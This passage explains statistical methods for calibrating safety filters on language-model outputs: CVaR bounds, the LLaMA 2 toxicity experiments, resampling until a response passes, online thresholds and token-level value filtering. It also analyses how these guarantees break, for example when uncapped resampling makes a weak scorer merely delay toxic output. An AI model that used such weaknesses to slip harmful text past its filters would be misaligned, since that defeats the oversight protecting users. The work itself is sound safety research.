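4. The developer computes an upper bound $\hat R^+(\lambda)$ on the VaR or CVaR of the n losses, repeats this for a grid of thresholds, and chooses the largest λ at which this bound and the bounds at all smaller thresholds are at most α.

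In symbols, the loss and the chosen threshold are

$$r_\lambda(x)=\max\{r(y): y\in C(x),\; r_m(y)<\lambda\}$$

$$\hat\lambda=\max\{\lambda:\hat R^+(\lambda')\le\alpha\ \text{ for all }\lambda'\le\lambda\}$$

Suppose the model gives five responses to one user prompt, with machine scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80 and human scores of 0.02, 0.30, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. The classifier underrated the second response.

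| Threshold λ | Responses kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 0.90 |

Raising the threshold never lowers the loss, because a looser filter keeps everything that a stricter one keeps. VaR and CVaR therefore never fall either, so the developer does not need the correction for multiple candidates that choosing among system prompts requires. Let λ* be the threshold at which the true risk equals α. The developer can choose a threshold looser than λ* only if the bound at λ* is too low. This happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds the developer tries.

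The average human score of the kept responses would not work the same way, because a looser filter can have a lower average. In the example, the average is 0.16 at a threshold of 0.15 and 0.12 at a threshold of 0.50.

### Why the bound covers any choice among the kept responses

A product usually shows only one of the kept responses. Every kept response has a human score of at most $r_\lambda(x)$, and VaR and CVaR are monotone, so a bound on the worst kept response also bounds whichever one the product shows. The product can show the response with the lowest machine score, the most informative one, or all of them and let the user choose. The developer can change this selection rule after calibration without collecting new data.

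This flexibility makes the filter stricter than necessary for a product that shows one response per user prompt. In population A, where each response has a 2% chance of being toxic, the worst of 32 responses is toxic for 48% of user prompts. The filter has to be strict enough to reduce that 48%, even though the user sees only one response. Calibration also needs many more ratings because people have to score every candidate, which means 192,000 responses for 6000 user prompts with 32 candidates each.

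### L-statistics

The developer can bound the risk at each threshold with the DKW inequality or the Berk–Jones bound, as in Prompt Risk Control. Chen and colleagues prefer the normal-approximation bound from the first section, which they derive from the theory of L-statistics. An L-statistic is a weighted sum of sorted observations, such as a median or a trimmed mean. The CVaR of a sample is also an L-statistic. For ten losses and β = 0.8, it gives each of the two largest a weight of one half and the rest a weight of zero.

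Under mild conditions, an L-statistic from a large sample is approximately normally distributed around the true value, which justifies the margin:

$$\hat R^+(\lambda)=\hat R(\lambda)+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

For δ = 0.05, $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645. For CVaR, the estimated variance has a simple form:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\Big(\max\{r_\lambda(x_i),\,q\}\Big)$$

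Here $q$ is the sample's own β-quantile. Losses below $q$ all count as $q$, so only the spread within the tail matters. For VaR, the variance depends on how densely the losses lie around the quantile, which is hard to estimate, and Chen and colleagues use 1000 bootstrap samples instead. (Their February 2025 preprint also prints a general variance formula in which the losses do not appear at all. It lacks the gaps between neighbouring sorted losses and is correct only if these are all equal. The CVaR formula does not have this problem.)

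For example, suppose n = 6000, β = 0.9, and the worst 10% of losses are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.4. The true CVaR is then 0.25. If the sample mirrors the population, the L-statistic bound is about 0.26 and the DKW bound is about 0.40.

The theorem behind the tighter bound holds only as the sample size n goes to infinity, although the preprint's introduction describes the guarantees as finite-sample. The DKW and Berk–Jones versions hold for every n.

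The theorem also assumes that the losses have a continuous distribution. Refusals violate this assumption because they all have a loss of exactly 0. This matters little for CVaR because refusals are at the bottom of the sorted list and the formula depends on the losses at the top.

### Filtering the responses of LLaMA 2

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 randomly drawn user prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 40 responses to each from LLaMA 2 7B. A first filter removed responses with a perplexity above 2.61 (higher perplexity means the model assigns the text a lower probability) and responses whose ROUGE-L overlap with one already in the set was above 0.26. Both cut-offs are medians over all generated responses, so the perplexity rule alone removes about half of them. Each candidate set had at most 32 responses.

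Chen and colleagues used the original Detoxify classifier in place of human raters. The machine score came from a copy of Detoxify retrained on a biased sample of the most and least toxic comments in a public dataset. They made three such copies, whose rankings of the responses had correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the original's. This let them vary how much the two scores disagreed, but the disagreement between two versions of one classifier may be milder than that between a classifier and people.

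The experiment used 60% of the user prompts to choose the threshold and the other 40% to test it, with δ = 0.05, β = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and α from 0.15 to 0.35. These α limits are far above the 0.05 of the Prompt Risk Control experiment, partly because they apply to the worst of many responses and partly because RealToxicityPrompts contains many toxic openings. According to the preprint's appendix, discarding the most toxic 10% of losses leaves a CVaR of about 0.35, and discarding 20% leaves about 0.14.

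All three versions kept the average realised CVaR on the test data below α. The L-statistic version came closest to α and needed the fewest sampled responses, followed by Berk–Jones and then DKW. The L-statistic version's distance from α hardly changed with β, while the other two became more conservative as β rose. The three versions ranked in the same order for VaR, where the L-statistic version was almost exactly at α.

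The tail floor from the first section explains much of this pattern. The table gives the lowest CVaR that each version can certify from 6000 user prompts when every loss in the sample is 0. The preprint uses the two-sided form of DKW, which has a margin of 0.0175 here.

| Bound | Valid for finite n | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW | yes | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.175 |
| Berk–Jones | yes | below 0.004 | below 0.008 | below 0.020 |
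| L-statistic | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.9 and α = 0.15, the DKW version cannot certify any threshold, not even one that makes the product refuse every user prompt.

The experiment is a weak test of the 95% confidence level. Chen and colleagues repeated the random split 15 times for the L-statistic and DKW versions and only 3 times for Berk–Jones, which takes longer to compute. A method that fails in 10% of calibrations would show no failure in 15 independent runs about one time in five. The runs are also not independent, because they all split the same 10,000 user prompts.

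The realised risk is close to α, which also suggests that it is the risk of the worst kept response. A single response picked from the set would usually have a lower harm score, so a product that shows one response should be safer than the plots indicate.

### Sampling until a response passes

The preprint describes a way to deploy the filter with less computation. The product samples responses to a user prompt one at a time and shows the first whose machine score is below $\hat\lambda$, instead of generating 40 responses to every prompt. This procedure has no limit on the number of samples and never leads to a refusal, whereas calibration used a limited number of responses that had passed the quality and similarity filters and counted an empty set as a refusal with a loss of 0.

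The guarantee still holds if the product draws at most N responses, as in calibration, and refuses when none passes. If the product went on to draw the remaining responses without showing them, the N draws would have the same distribution as in calibration. The response shown would be one of those the filter keeps, so its score would be at most that of the worst kept response. The product also has to apply the quality and similarity filters with the same rules and in the same order as in calibration, including the comparison with earlier candidates that failed the toxicity threshold. Otherwise it may show a kind of response that calibration removed before anyone rated it.

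If the product keeps sampling beyond N draws, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose that every response has a 20% chance of being toxic, with a human score of 1, and that the machine score is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the text. With 40 draws, β = 0.9 and α = 0.15, the true CVaR is within the limit for thresholds up to about 0.0019. At that threshold the filter keeps nothing for 93% of user prompts, and the product meets the limit by refusing them. If the product instead samples until the filter keeps a response, it draws about 530 responses on average. The response it shows is then toxic 20% of the time, as it would be with no filter, and the CVaR is 1.

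Chen and colleagues stress that their result holds however misaligned the machine scores are with the human ones. This is correct for a product that refuses when a response fails the filter, but if the product resamples until a response passes, a bad scorer only delays the harmful response.

The size of the gap depends on how often the capped product would refuse. Let ρ be the share of user prompts for which none of the N draws passes. The capped and the uncapped product show the same response to all other user prompts, so their losses differ only for a share ρ of the population, and by at most 1. Because the CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs,

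$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\text{no cap})\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\text{cap})+\frac{\rho}{1-\beta}$$

With ρ = 1% and β = 0.9, continued sampling can add up to 0.10 to the CVaR. For VaR, a guarantee at level β becomes one at level β−ρ. A developer can estimate ρ from the calibration data by counting the empty sets, but a guarantee would need an upper bound on ρ, which would use part of δ. These formulas assume that both products apply the same quality and similarity filters.

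The gap is likely to do the most harm on user prompts whose responses rarely pass. If the model's responses to a user prompt are almost all toxic, the few that pass may be ones the scorer misjudged. For other user prompts, continued sampling may replace a refusal with a harmless answer. The calibration data cannot distinguish the two cases, because an empty set contains no passing response to rate.

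The same four researchers later described the product differently in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They state that the model abstains when the filter rejects all K candidates, and that the loss is then 0. They call this the same deployment protocol as in the 2025 paper. The guarantee holds with abstention, but the later paper does not discuss the preprint's proposal to sample until a response passes.

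A developer who wants to avoid refusals could calibrate the uncapped product by scoring the first response that passes the filter for each user prompt. This is an ordinary single-sample loss, but it can rise when the filter gets stricter, because a stricter filter may reject one response and pass a later one with a worse human score. The shortcut for choosing the threshold would then not apply, and the developer would have to treat each threshold as a separate candidate, as with system prompts. Other methods also commonly cap the number of draws. For example, *SAFER*, a 2026 method for filtering a model's answers to questions, calibrates the number of samples within a fixed maximum and abstains if no number within it achieves the required risk level.

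### A few user prompts can dominate the cost

Let $a(x)$ be the acceptance probability of a user prompt, the chance that one sampled response has a machine score below $\hat\lambda$. The number of draws until the first success then follows a geometric distribution with a mean of $1/a(x)$. The preprint measures the cost of deployment by averaging this over user prompts:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\hat\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{a(x)}\right]$$

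The average of $1/a(x)$ can be much larger than one divided by the average of $a(x)$. Suppose that 99% of user prompts have an acceptance probability of 0.9 and the other 1% have one of 0.001. The average acceptance probability is 0.89, and one divided by that is about 1.1. But the average number of draws per user prompt is 0.99 × 1.11 + 0.01 × 1000 = 11.1, and the rare group accounts for 90% of it. If a single user prompt in the population could never pass, the average number of draws would be infinite.

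A cap removes most of this cost. With at most 40 draws, the expected number of draws for a user prompt is

$$\frac{1-(1-a(x))^{40}}{a(x)}$$

which is 39 for the rare group. The average over all user prompts falls from 11.1 to 1.5, and the product refuses about 1% of them.

The average number of responses that must be sampled to get one that passes is also hard to estimate. If a user prompt has an acceptance probability of 0.001, there is a 96% chance that none of its 40 responses will pass, and the estimate of $1/a(x)$ is then 1/0. The preprint estimates the probabilities by simulation but does not explain how it treats such cases. In the example, leaving them out would give an average of about 1.1, a tenth of the true value.

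The reported overhead fell as the machine scores agreed more closely with the human scores. When the classifier ranks responses badly, the developer has to set a very low threshold to exclude the harmful responses it has underrated, which also excludes many harmless ones. A better classifier reduces the number of draws or refusals the product needs to meet the guarantee, but it does not make the guarantee more valid.

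### When user prompts change over time

A threshold from a single calibration applies only while the user prompts keep coming from the same population. The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues does not require this condition. User prompts arrive one at a time, and the product adjusts its threshold $\lambda_t$ after each one. The loss $R_t$ is again the worst human score among the accepted responses.

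The method uses the formula for CVaR as a minimum over a threshold, which appeared in the proof of the CVaR ordering. In each round it keeps a running estimate $c_t$ of the β-quantile of the losses and computes a substitute loss

$$\ell_t=c_t+\frac{(R_t-c_t)^+}{1-\beta}$$

It then moves the filter threshold by a small step γ:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\gamma\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Suppose $c_t$ is 0.05, with the paper's settings of β = 0.85, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. If the worst accepted response scores 0, the substitute loss is 0.05 and the threshold rises by 0.0025. If it scores 0.5, the substitute loss is 3.05 and the threshold falls by 0.1475, which tightens the filter 59 times as much as the first case loosens it.

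The guarantee has no δ and holds for any user prompts, even ones an attacker chooses after seeing the current threshold. It bounds the CVaR of the T losses that actually occurred by α plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. With the settings above, the constants in the proofs still allow this term to be between 0.1 and 0.2 after 10,000 user prompts, which is at least as large as the target. The paper also proves that the quantile estimate, one of the two parts of the method, cannot improve faster than $1/\sqrt T$ in the worst case.

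This guarantee applies to the whole run, not to any part of it. If 100 of 10,000 user prompts had a loss of 1 and the rest had a loss of 0, the CVaR at β = 0.85 would be 100/1500, or about 0.067. The run would meet the target of 0.1 even if all 100 of those prompts came in the same hour.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 3B on RealToxicityPrompts, again with Detoxify in place of human raters. In one setting the data distribution stayed the same, in another the sampling shifted gradually towards more toxic responses, and in a third it also jumped at random. After a burn-in of 100 rounds, the method kept the realised CVaR near the target in all three. With a fixed threshold, chosen with L-statistics on the first 1000 cases, the CVaR stayed well below the target and the model was far too cautious. This is surprising for the setting without shift, where the 2025 experiment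 suggests the CVaR should be close to α. The smaller calibration set may explain part of the difference, since its margin is about 2.4 times as wide as with 6000 user prompts.

To update the threshold, a chatbot operator needs the human score of the accepted responses after every user prompt. The operator would have to pay people to rate responses continuously or trust a second classifier. In the paper's other experiment, on a portfolio of US shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, the loss is known each day for free.

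### Filtering token by token

The filters discussed so far judge complete responses, and their guarantees apply to a population of user prompts. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) filters each token while the model is writing and considers the risk for each user prompt separately.

They count a complete response as either safe or unsafe. The value of a partial response is the probability that it will end up safe if the model continues as usual:

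$$V_t=\mathbb{P}\big(\text{safe}\,\big|\,x,\,y_1,\dots,y_t\big)$$

Before the first token, the value is $1-p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the exceedance probability of the user prompt. At each step, the filter allows only tokens after which the value is at least a threshold $c$, and the model samples from those tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. In the toy model with two openings, the refusal has a value of 1 and the set of instructions has a value of 0, so any $c$ above 0 leaves only the refusal.

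Einbinder and colleagues prove that this filter never lowers the expected safety of any user prompt. The value before a step equals the average value after it, weighted by the token probabilities, so removing the lowest-value tokens at any step cannot lower that average. The probability of a safe ending also stays at or above $c$ once the model has chosen an allowed token. Both results hold for each user prompt, which no bound over a population can guarantee.

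If the losses are pass/fail and the filter does not increase $p(x)$ for any user prompt, it cannot increase the VaR or CVaR of the single-sample, expected or maximum loss. Bounds certified for the unfiltered model in earlier sections would therefore remain valid with the filter.

All of this requires the true value, which nobody knows. In practice, a small neural network estimates it from the model's internal activations, and an estimate can be wrong in either direction. The guarantee that Einbinder and colleagues give for the estimated filter concerns a different quantity, the share of safe responses that the filter changes. For the true value, a short argument limits this share. When the value first drops below $c$, the response has a chance of less than $c$ of ending up safe. So for every unsafe response that the filter catches, it disturbs fewer than $c/(1-c)$ safe ones on average. The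 model produces unsafe responses with probability $p(x)$, and dividing by the probability of a safe response gives

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{filter intervenes}\,\big|\,x,\,\text{safe}\big)\;\le\;\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

With $c$ = 0.3 and a 10% chance of an unsafe response, the filter changes at most 4.8% of safe responses. When the filter uses the estimated value, the developer chooses $c$ on a held-out set of safe responses so that the share changed stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee limits how often the filter changes safe responses, but it does not limit harm, since a filter that never intervenes also satisfies it.

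The filter also never refuses. At each step it draws K candidate tokens and takes the first with a high enough estimated value. If all K fail, it takes the one with the highest estimate, even though that is below $c$. If the filter used the true value, some allowed token would always exist after the first step, because the values of the next tokens average to the current one. K random draws could still miss it. Like sampling without a cap, the fallback keeps the product responsive, but it gives up the minimum level of safety in the cases where the filter matters most.

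The table shows the share of harmless responses on three collections of user prompts. Controlled decoding is an earlier method that raises the probability of high-value tokens but does not exclude any tokens.

| User prompts | Safe responses the filter may change | No filter | Value filter | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | up to 45% | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | up to 85% | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% |
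| BeaverTails | up to 65% | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% |

The standard errors for the two methods are between 1.7 and 2.9 percentage points. The limits in the second column are very loose, so the methods may have changed a large share of the safe responses while making these gains in safety. Controlled decoding ran at the weakest of its five settings, so the last column probably understates what it can achieve. In the paper's wider comparison, the value filter kept responses more similar to the original model's than the other methods did, with about the same balance of safety and helpfulness.

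Llama 3.1 8B provided the safety labels for training the value estimate and also judged the final responses, so harm it fails to detect would be missing from both the labels and the evaluation. The percentages are averages over user prompts, with no stated δ. To get a harm guarantee for this filter, a developer would have to draw a new calibration set with the filter switched on and bound the VaR or CVaR of the resulting losses.
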